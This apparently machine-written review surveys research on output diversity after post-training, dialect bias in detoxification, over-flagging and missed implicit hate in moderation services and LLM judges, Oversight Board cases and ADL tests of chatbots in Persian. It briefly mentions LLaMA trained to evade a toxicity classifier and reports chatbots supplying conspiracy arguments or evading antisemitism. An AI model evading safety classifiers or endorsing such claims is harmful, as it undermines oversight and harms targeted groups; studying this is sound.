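| Set | Messages | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Bring a cake." "Bring a chair." "Bring a friend." | 5/9 = 0.56 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
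| B | "Bring a cake." "Please bake something." "Homemade sponges welcome." | 9/9 = 1 | 6/6 = 1 |

Set A has nine words but only five different ones, because "bring" and "a" each occur three times. But it asks parents for three different things, while all of set B asks for home baking. Distinct-n measures only the variety of wording, so a model can score well by paraphrasing one idea or by writing nonsense. The measure favours short texts, because longer ones repeat common words such as "the". It also doesn't show that both sets are in standard English.

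When Wen and colleagues trained LLaMA to evade a classifier, its wording became more repetitive by this measure, but its insinuations may have been as varied as before.

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured variety with a version of distinct-n that corrects for length and with two measures of meaning. One compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. The other counts how often sentences from different answers contradict or imply each other.

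### Training for better answers

Kirk and colleagues started with a version of LLaMA-7B that had learned to summarise Reddit posts by imitating human summaries. They then trained it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people would probably prefer. Before and after this training, the model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. RLHF made the summaries better, but it also made the summaries of any one post much more alike in wording and meaning, though they contradicted each other about as often as before.

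The reward includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Increasing this penalty made the summaries worse and more alike, even though the starting model was more varied.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) notes that researchers widely blame safety-driven post-training for increasingly uniform outputs. The summarisation experiment by Kirk and colleagues can't support that view, because its reward was for good summaries, not for avoiding harm. They also saw no meaningful difference in variety in early tests on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

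A preliminary experiment in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) has the same limitation. On requests people had sent to chatbots, the base version of Llama-3 (the model straight after pretraining) produced 3.15 times as many distinct groups of answers as the post-trained version. The post-trained version's average quality score was 5.95 times as high. Some of the base model's variety was probably useless, because an irrelevant answer can count as a new group.

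To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers need two models that differ only in that training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) makes this comparison on harmless questions in several languages, and defines "safety cost" as the resulting loss of usefulness. Researchers could use the same pairs of models to check for a loss of variety. Any such loss may differ between models, since *aiXamine* (2026) found that the balance between safety and usefulness depends mainly on how developers post-train a model.

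### Metaphors about time

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that answers to the same request were very similar, both within one model and across models. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers formed two main groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had a language model note what each of 750 answers compared time to, and then calculated the effective number of comparisons:

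N = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is each comparison's share of the total. Two equally common comparisons give N = 2, and a nine-to-one split gives 1.4. N was 6.2 for all the models' answers, but only 1.9 for those that gave a single metaphor instead of a list. A river appeared in 80.5% of all the answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The answers were therefore very repetitive, but they centred on one metaphor instead of two.

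Schaeffer and colleagues also question how *Artificial Hivemind* measures convergence. *Artificial Hivemind* treats a similarity above 0.8 between two answers' embeddings as a sign of convergence. The table shows how often pairs of answers from that study's models exceed this threshold.

| Pairs of answers | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | about 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20% to 32% |
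| To the same request, whatever the ideas | 61% |

The original study compared the last figure with the first, which makes the models look extraordinarily uniform. But two answers to the same request share a topic, a rough length and a chatty tone, so they can pass the similarity threshold even if one describes a river and the other a thief. Comparing the last figure with the middle row is fairer, and still shows a sizeable excess.

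Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. A river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be repeating what people have written. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Rewording the request helps somewhat. With the most effective wordings, such as telling the model that it is a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) is more pessimistic about quick remedies. It reports that making a model choose its words more randomly adds more incoherence than novelty.

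### Where the narrowing begins

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested two families of open models after each stage of post-training. Answers to the same request were already very similar after the first stage, supervised fine-tuning. The later stages, which reward preferred or correct answers, made them only a little more similar.

To find out whether the first stage causes the similarity, the researchers trained Llama-3.1 8B on 950 general sample answers and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors concerned the five subjects of the test, yet for four of them the model tended to produce one particular comparison. These tendencies presumably came from pretraining.

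Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich made no difference, and the model still compared time to a river most often, in 48% of its answers. It did learn the sandwich comparison once the example appeared five to seven times, so Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that this stage can reveal and amplify a preference but not introduce one slightly overstates the result.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 models from the Olmo 3 family on 15 tasks. The same training method affected variety differently depending on the training data. This seems to conflict with the sandwich experiment, but the two results are compatible if pretraining determines which answer a model favours and the post-training data determines how strongly the model favours it. Much of the sameness would then exist even without safety training, though neither study isolates the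 effect of that training.

### Dialects and subjects

The evidence that safety measures leave people out is older and more direct. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four methods to GPT-2:

- training it further on harmless text
- adjusting its internal values as it wrote
- steering it with a second, smaller model, much as DExperts does
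- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic

They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Adjusting the internal values multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in what they call White-aligned English and by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minorities. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times higher on African-American English than on the same messages in White-aligned English. With the second model at its strongest setting, that ratio approached 400.

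Perplexity can exaggerate such differences, because it rises sharply when a text contains even a few words to which a model gives almost no probability. Human judgements are easier to interpret. Crowdworkers compared the four methods' continuations with plain GPT-2's for 50 openings in each dialect. All the methods reduced toxicity, but quality fell more for the African-American English openings, most of all in how well the continuations kept to the topic.

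Xu and colleagues blame the labels in the training data. Annotators who don't know African-American English tend to mark it as toxic, and the names of groups are misleadingly associated with abuse, a problem Hartvigsen and colleagues tried to avoid in ToxiGen. Any method that relies on a classifier trained on such labels steers the model away from both the dialect and the names.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern when they removed documents with high Perspective scores from a model's training data. The model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well without the filter, but was worse at predicting those about women with it. The filter worsened predictions most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which were the easiest to predict without it.

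The strictly filtered model produced at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of openings in African-American English, against 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters found similar toxicity for the two dialects in a sample of the continuations, so at least some of the gap came from Perspective's own bias. Of the filtered model's texts that Perspective scored as probably toxic, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept filtering until no text received such a score could have removed a lot of harmless text about gay people.

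Perplexity can also hide exclusion. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on finished texts lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, the model's loss on a text of n tokens can't rise by more than

−(ln ε) / n per token

Suppose a filter blocks three quarters of the texts that mention women but no other texts. For texts of 100 tokens, the loss per token rises by at most 1.39/100, or about 0.014, which is too small to notice. Yet texts that mention women could become almost four times rarer.

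Xu and Welbl tested models that are now very old, but the bias may have survived in a newer part of training. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* cites 2025 work in which reward models, which score answers during post-training, penalised African-American English.

### False alarms on harmless text

A language model that judges other people's text can silence the same groups by flagging harmless remarks. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested LLaMA-2-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo on three datasets with five different prompts. On Latent Hatred, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points with every prompt. LLaMA-2's recall was also higher than its precision with most prompts, while GPT-3.5-Turbo was fairly balanced. The researchers attribute the errors to harmless texts that mention a minority alongside an unpleasant subject, such as a news item about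 vandals targeting Black women.

These gaps between recall and precision depend partly on the share of texts that are hateful, so they can't be read as false-alarm rates. A detector with 80% recall that wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts would show no gap if half the texts were hateful, but a 30-point gap if a fifth were.

The models' confidence was of little use in identifying their mistakes. On Latent Hatred, Mixtral's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The highest AUC for any model and method was 0.67.

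In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) do give false-alarm rates. They asked GPT-4o whether comments were toxic, using only comments that human annotators had not marked as hateful, offensive or toxic. The table shows the share that GPT-4o flagged, calculated from the published counts.

| Collection | With offensive words | Without offensive words |
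|---|---|---|
| IsHate (hate speech from several platforms) | 73% | 7.9% |
| SBIC (Reddit, Twitter and hate sites) | 36% | 7.2% |
| Civil Comments (news sites) | 49% | 5.6% |

Comments without offensive words accounted for about two fifths of the false alarms because there were so many of them. The rates also depend on the threshold. When GPT-4o instead rated Civil Comments from 1 to 5, a threshold of 3 flagged 15% of the comments without offensive words, while a threshold of 4 flagged 0.9%.

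Some of these false alarms may not be errors. The IsHate labels concern hate speech, so a comment full of swearing can be labelled harmless and still be toxic in the ordinary sense. One of the comments counted as a false alarm by GPT-4 Turbo reads "Silence would suit you better." This is a veiled insult, so the model's label is arguably more accurate than the annotators' label.

Larger models generally raised fewer false alarms than smaller ones, but Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-4 Turbo's errors were more closely tied to certain topics, such as politics and conspiracy theories, than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. They infer this indirectly, by asking each model to imagine who had written a comment and in what situation, and then measuring which topics came up in the replies.

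In a more direct test, they placed different introductions before the same 5,000 harmless comments. The table gives the percentage of comments each model flagged.

| Who made the comment | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone", discussing "something" | 0.60 | 0.98 | 5.56 |
| A colleague, discussing the workplace | 0.74 | 1.34 | 5.02 |
| A politician, discussing politics | 0.86 | 1.88 | 6.16 |
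| A Democrat, discussing politics | 0.60 | 1.36 | 5.74 |
| A Republican, discussing politics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 6.62 |

Naming a Republican instead of "someone" added 58 false alarms for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4. So the introduction affects the verdict, but this test gives no reason to think the more capable model is more biased.

### Equal scores for every group

In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) inserted the names of different groups into the same sentence and compared the toxicity scores. With GPT-3.5-Turbo and sentences from Latent Hatred, the average variance was between 0.11 and 0.12, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of the 0-to-1 scale. Their correction reduced the variance to around 0.00007.

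The correction is mostly an instruction to keep the model's scores for the different groups within 0.02 of each other, and to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to them in turn so that they aren't identical. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, almost exactly the improved result. The experiment therefore shows that the model can follow the instruction, but not that its judgement became any fairer. Ren and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and a model that gave every sentence a score of 0.5 would have beaten their method on this measure.

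Equal scores can also be wrong when the harm is implicit. "Fathers buy their cakes" draws on a stereotype and "Accountants buy their cakes" doesn't, so a model that detected the insult would give the two sentences different scores.

### Whether better readers would permit more

A model that reads implicit meanings well could in principle permit irony, bigoted characters in novels, reclaimed insults and counterspeech (speech that answers or criticises hate) that a list of forbidden words would block. Larger models have lower false-alarm rates, which gives this idea some support. But GPT-4o flagged harmless comments five to nine times as often when they contained offensive words, so it still seems to have relied heavily on the words themselves.

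Wang and colleagues didn't sort the comments by type, so we can't tell from their figures how GPT-4o treats irony or counterspeech. But the mistakes reported by Brook and Markov, and by Kruk and colleagues, are discouraging, since some involved a warning against extremism and passages that mentioned a dogwhistle without endorsing it.

Understanding the text may not be enough to decide whether a model should use a reclaimed word. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity, so its own text shouldn't include such words even where members of the group can safely use them. They accept that this policy would be wrong for some applications, presumably including help with a novelist's dialogue. Frank discussion raises a similar difficulty, since leaving out a patient's age or race can avoid stereotypes in medical answers but make the diagnosis less accurate, according to *Magic,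 Madness, Heaven, Sin*.

### Whether a model that looks for harm finds it everywhere

The opposite worry is that a model told to look for hidden harm will see it in innocent remarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the bare comment "Yes you are." to be toxic. When asked why such comments were toxic, GPT models gave stock phrases about someone wanting to belittle another person. But the question already described the comments as toxic, so the replies show only that a model will supply a hidden insult when asked for one.

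A better test would vary the suspicion and keep the texts the same. The five versions of the question that Zhang and colleagues used come fairly close. In one version, the model also had to name the target of the statement, which hints that there is one. LLaMA-2's recall on Latent Hatred then exceeded its precision by 24 points, compared with 17 points for a plain yes-or-no question. When the model had to explain its answer, recall and precision were roughly equal. But the gap was largest when the model only had to fill in a blank with "hateful" or "neutral", so suspicion can't be the whole explanation.

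A system can find more hidden harm without flagging everything. The one that Gajewska and colleagues tested on ToxiGen caught most of the hateful statements with few false alarms. But false alarms are easier to avoid on ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues found much less over-sensitivity there than on the other collections, because its harmless statements seldom mention a minority together with a sensitive subject. The same system might do considerably worse on real posts about crime or politics.

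None of these experiments measures both the implicit harm in a chatbot's own replies and the variety of those replies. Xu's and Welbl's studies came closest because they examined toxicity and the treatment of minorities in the same models, but neither measured veiled insults separately. The studies of metaphors and summaries did not measure harm, and the studies of false alarms had models judge text rather than write it.

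*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compares training methods on both safety and diversity, using a language model as the judge. A similar comparison could test the hopeful claim if it included requests for satire, fiction and replies to prejudice, and if readers who know the relevant stereotypes and coded language checked the answers for veiled insults.

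## Evidence from deployed chatbots and moderation services

The experiments so far mostly used models that researchers ran themselves. A newspaper that wants to screen readers' comments is more likely to rent a moderation service from a large company, and a reader who wonders whether a phrase is offensive will probably ask a commercial chatbot. Outsiders have tested some of these products, usually without access to their inner workings or training data.

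### An audit of five moderation services

For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services between March and August 2024: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's Moderation, and Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw.

The texts came from four existing English collections. The researchers treated two as mainly implicit (ToxiGen, which GPT-3 wrote, and SBIC, which people wrote) and two as mainly explicit (Civil Comments and HateXplain). Each service scores each text for several kinds of harm, and the researchers counted a text as flagged if its highest relevant score was above 0.5.

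Each cell of the table gives the miss rate, then the share of harmless texts the service flagged, both in per cent.

| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 / 7 | 25 / 13 | 8 / 8 | 20 / 44 |
| Google | 36 / 39 | 22 / 50 | 2 / 58 | 4 / 77 |
| Microsoft | 64 / 16 | 42 / 32 | 28 / 20 | 10 / 61 |
| OpenAI | 54 / 6 | 53 / 9 | 26 / 17 | 9 / 41 |
| Perspective | 75 / 1 | 55 / 22 | 21 / 3 | 21 / 42 |

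(The 54% for OpenAI on ToxiGen is a correction. The paper prints 33.2%, but half the texts were hateful, so accuracy should be 100% minus the average of the two error rates. This works for the other four services. For OpenAI, an accuracy of 70.3% and a false-alarm rate of 5.6% imply a miss rate of about 54%.)

Four of the five services missed more than half of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. Google missed the fewest hateful texts in every collection, but only because it flagged so much, including three quarters of the harmless posts in HateXplain.

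Perspective let through 75% of the ToxiGen statements tested, close to the 72.3% that Wen and colleagues had measured on statements from the same collection. Two independent groups therefore found that a widely used service let through most of this material.

### Missed hints and cautious thresholds

The miss rates that Wen and colleagues reported could result from a failure to recognise hints or from a high threshold for flagging them. In their audit, Hartmann and colleagues partly separated these explanations by also calculating the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

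On ToxiGen, Perspective's AUC was 0.83 and OpenAI's was 0.87, yet Perspective flagged only a quarter of the hateful statements. Many of them must have scored higher than most harmless statements but still below 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught a good number of these. It would have helped much less with Microsoft and Google, whose AUCs were 0.67 and 0.65. (ToxiGen had been public since 2022, so some of the companies may have trained on it, which would flatter their scores.)

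The threshold may be a reasonable choice for some sites. Suppose 1% of a website's comments are hateful, and the services perform as they did on ToxiGen. About 17% of the comments Perspective flagged would be hateful, compared with 8% for OpenAI and less than 2% for Google. A site that deletes flagged comments automatically might reasonably prefer Perspective, even though it misses the most hate. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that companies give customers better guidance on choosing a threshold, which seems right, since a customer who keeps it at 0.5 may not realise how much veiled hate gets through.

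### How much the services rely on group names

Hartmann and colleagues attribute both kinds of error mainly to the services' reliance on the names of groups. A harmless sentence that mentions gay people gets a high score, and a hateful one that avoids naming its target gets a low score.

To test this, they used 34 pairs of words to replace the name of a minority in a sentence with that of a majority group, leaving everything else unchanged. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. Names for Latin American people mostly lowered scores slightly. The swaps affected OpenAI's service the least.

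The researchers also estimated how much each word contributed to a misclassification, by hiding words in different combinations and measuring how the score changed. For Google, 26 of the 50 words that contributed most to false alarms on ToxiGen were names of groups. In the hateful statements that services missed, pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" had lowered the score. One would expect these results from a program that adds up the associations of individual words without working out what the sentence implies.

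The explanation that group names trigger false alarms fits some services better than others. Google flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, of which only 200 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Perspective flagged about 1% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, which mention the same groups as the hateful ones, so a group's name alone wasn't enough to trigger it. Google also flagged many harmless statements about Muslims, but swapping the word "Muslim" in or out had little effect on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words, such as "Islam", caused these false alarms.

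Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false alarms and 1,086 misses. They classified between 19% and 28% of each service's misses as implicit hate. Another 8% to 15% referred to the target group by a name that the service apparently didn't recognise. Coded terms would cause this second kind of miss.

Reclaimed insults made up 10% of the false alarms from OpenAI, 6% from Amazon, 4% from Microsoft and none from Google or Perspective. Counterspeech made up 6% to 9%. These are shares of each service's mistakes, so they don't measure how often a service flags a reclaimed word. Google's share could be zero because it makes so many other errors. The readers also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless.

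### What has become of the five services

Companies have withdrawn or are withdrawing three of the five products. OpenAI shut down its text-moderation models in October 2025 and directed customers to a newer one, omni-moderation, according to its *Deprecations* page. Microsoft has replaced Azure Content Moderator with Azure AI Content Safety and will retire the older service by February 2027, according to its *Content Moderator documentation*. Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand for a separate tool of this kind and offers customers no direct help with migration.

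The other two services, from Amazon and Google, remain available. Amazon closed several Comprehend features to new customers in 2026, but AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* does not list toxicity detection among them. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* still gives developers instructions for using Google's service.

The main improvement claimed for the replacements is better language coverage. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the classifiers in its old service worked only in English, while the new service handles many languages and has no built-in list of forbidden words. The lack of a word list may help with reclaimed insults, but it doesn't show that the service can recognise hints. Hartmann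 and colleagues designed their audit to be repeatable, and someone would need to repeat it on these products before applying the 2024 figures to them.

The end of Perspective will also affect research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 223 papers that used the service, not counting general critiques of it. Researchers tested Perspective itself in 83 of them and used it as a tool in the other 140, for example to measure online abuse, filter training text or score what language models write. Much of the work on detoxification uses it for such scoring. From January 2027, nobody will be able to rerun those experiments with the original measure. This may help if researchers turn to human readers instead, but they could equally turn to another classifier that misses implicit hate.

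### Two posts that Meta left up

The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that can overrule Meta's decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. Its cases show some of what happens to a post after a classifier has scored it, which an audit with ready-made texts can't show.

The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerns two posts from May 2025 that used a monkey emoji to refer to Black people. One was a joke video from Brazil about football clubs competing for young players, and the other was a comment in Ireland under a video condemning a racist incident. Neither post contained a racist word, and readers had to work out from the context who the emoji referred to.

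Meta's systems flagged both posts as possible violations. A classifier then classified the Brazilian post as harmless and took no action on the Irish one because it couldn't confidently identify the language, which was English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 reported the Irish one, but the reports weren't given high enough priority for a person to review them. When users appealed, human reviewers left both posts up. Meta sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. Meta removed both posts in July, after the Board had taken up the cases.

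This chain of errors is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A better classifier might have caught the Brazilian post, but the human reviewers had the surrounding text and still got both cases wrong. Meta blamed ambiguous context, incomplete reviews and misapplied guidance, as well as problems with language and software. The cases also complicate the usual comparison between models and people, because researchers treat careful annotators' labels as the truth, while working moderators may be tired or badly briefed.

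Meta told the Board that its classifiers concentrate on explicit violations in order to avoid wrongful removals. The company had therefore chosen to miss more violations, as happens with a high threshold. The Board's own search suggests a reason for this choice, since banning the emoji would mostly remove innocent posts. Among the 150 most popular public posts with the emoji on each platform, most showed monkeys, memes or harmless pranks. Some discussed racism that people had suffered, and some users who appeared to be Black used the emoji about themselves.

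Two cases can't show how often Meta misses coded hate. The Board chose them because something had gone wrong, and nobody outside the company can count similar posts that Meta removed correctly or that no one reported.

### Language models as a second opinion

Neither case involved language models. Meta said it had begun using them more widely in 2025 as a second check, mainly on posts that its other systems had already flagged for removal.

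A language model that reviews only the posts a classifier has flagged can prevent wrongful removals, but it can't find implicit hate that the classifier missed. In an invented example, a classifier flags 40 of 100 implicitly hateful posts and 500 harmless ones, and the language model confirms 36 of the 40 and 100 of the 500. The share of removals that are justified rises from 7% to 26%. But the platform now removes 36 hateful posts instead of 40, and the language model never sees the 60 that the classifier passed. Laboratory tests in which models outperform classifiers at recognising implicit hate would therefore be little evidence of how much of it such a platform removes.

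This may change, because Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced models for moderation. The company expects the models to catch more violations and to work in 98% of the languages that people use online, according to *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues. The four writers, who chair the Oversight Board, welcomed the plan but warned that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language".

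The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes language models' difficulty with coded language as a well-known risk but gives no measurements. The Board repeated the warning when it opened an inquiry in October. The warning is consistent with experiments in which models misjudged many metaphors and dogwhistles, but the mistakes with emoji don't support it, because only classifiers and people made them.

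The inquiry's questions don't mention coded language directly either. The Board asks how language models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, how companies should test them, and how a model can take context into account without bias or invented details. The last question comes closest, because a moderator that looks for hidden meanings has to supply background that the post leaves out, and a language model may make some of it up.

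In a public comment, CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that campaigns against online antisemitism, argues that coded terms, wordplay between languages, jokes and disclaimers can all make a harmful post look innocent. One example is an everyday emoji that refers to Jews only because of how the word for it sounds. CyberWell picked its examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often a language model would miss such posts.

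The inquiry could eventually produce better evidence than any outside audit, because the Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The most useful figures would come from people checking a random sample of the posts the system left up, since complaints and appeals reveal only the misses somebody noticed. It is unclear whether Meta would let the Board publish such figures.

### Chatbots in Persian and English

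Chatbots raise a different problem because a user may phrase a prejudiced idea as an ordinary question. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested this in March 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran.

For ADL's *Lost in Translation*, researchers wrote eight questions that someone exposed to conspiracy theories might ask about the war. They put each question ten times in English and ten times in Persian to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1. That makes 640 answers, although the report gives the total as 800. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated the Persian answers into English, and a native speaker checked a random sample of 20. The researchers started from GPT-4.1's summary of the main themes, then read the answers themselves.

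The researchers concluded that all four chatbots rejected antisemitic ideas less clearly in Persian. Asked whether the American president was a puppet of the Jews, Grok answered in English that there was no credible evidence for this claim. One of its Persian answers said only that he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense".

The question most relevant to implicit harm contained a Persian adjective that disparages people by likening them to Jews. Persian speakers know it is insulting but use it casually. Gemini's English answers always pointed out the antisemitism, while its Persian answers rarely did and mostly discussed international politics.

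The English version of this question was easier, though, because the literal translation is so unusual that it immediately reads as a slur, whereas the Persian word is familiar and easy to overlook. The ADL acknowledges this, and suggests that the word appears in models' training data more often in ordinary use than in texts that criticise it. If so, the finding matches GPT-3's results on dogwhistles, where the model did best with terms that its training data had probably often explained.

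In one Persian answer, Gemini noted that the word often describes bad moral qualities, but it didn't object to the word and set it aside to analyse the two countries' interests. Several experiments had already suggested that a model may recognise more of a hidden meaning than its answer reveals. Here a commercial chatbot did much the same with a question that an ordinary user could have asked.

Other differences were unrelated to hints. ChatGPT's English answers included nearly 300 links, while its Persian answers included none, and some Persian answers from several chatbots treated the war as hypothetical. The chatbots may have searched the web less often in Persian, in which case some of the vagueness may have come from a lack of current information. Crescenzi and colleagues had found no consistent disadvantage in giving Llama its instructions in Italian, but those instructions specified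 what the model should look for, and the ADL's questions did not.

### What a campaign body's scoring can show

The ADL wrote the questions, set the standard for a good answer and judged the answers. It publishes enough answers side by side to convince a reader that they differ between languages, and it acknowledges that its standard is a Western one, which Persian speakers reviewed. However, it doesn't report how many answers in each language pointed out the antisemitism, and the judges knew which language they were reading. The report is therefore good evidence that there is a problem, but it doesn't establish how large the problem is or which chatbot is worst.

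Some of the questions are also political. When asking whether Iran spreads antisemitism, the ADL wants a definite "yes" and treats a more guarded answer as a failing. That may be fair on the evidence, but it measures directness on a disputed subject rather than the ability to recognise an insult.

The ADL's leaders criticised the models more strongly than its researchers did. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* quotes the chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, as saying that the models "fueled conspiracy theories about Jews". The ADL's report says that many of the Persian answers reflected the language in the training data rather than failing. A few of its examples, such as Grok's half-hearted denials, support Greenblatt's charge, but most show evasion.

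An earlier ADL test, the AI Index of January 2026, compared six models. Grok came last at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist material, according to the OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. In one task, described in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, researchers showed the models a magazine cover blaming Zionists for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked for arguments in support. Many responses supplied them. The cover made its claim explicitly, so the task tested whether a model would support a conspiracy theory, not whether it could recognise one that was only implied.

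Public bodies have done little directly comparable work. The closest is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), which tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It reports how often they refused requests, so readers can compare results, which the ADL's report doesn't allow. But the requests concerned political criticism. A similar test of coded language would have to measure, in each language, how often a chatbot lets an insult pass and how often it objects when someone only asks what the insult means.
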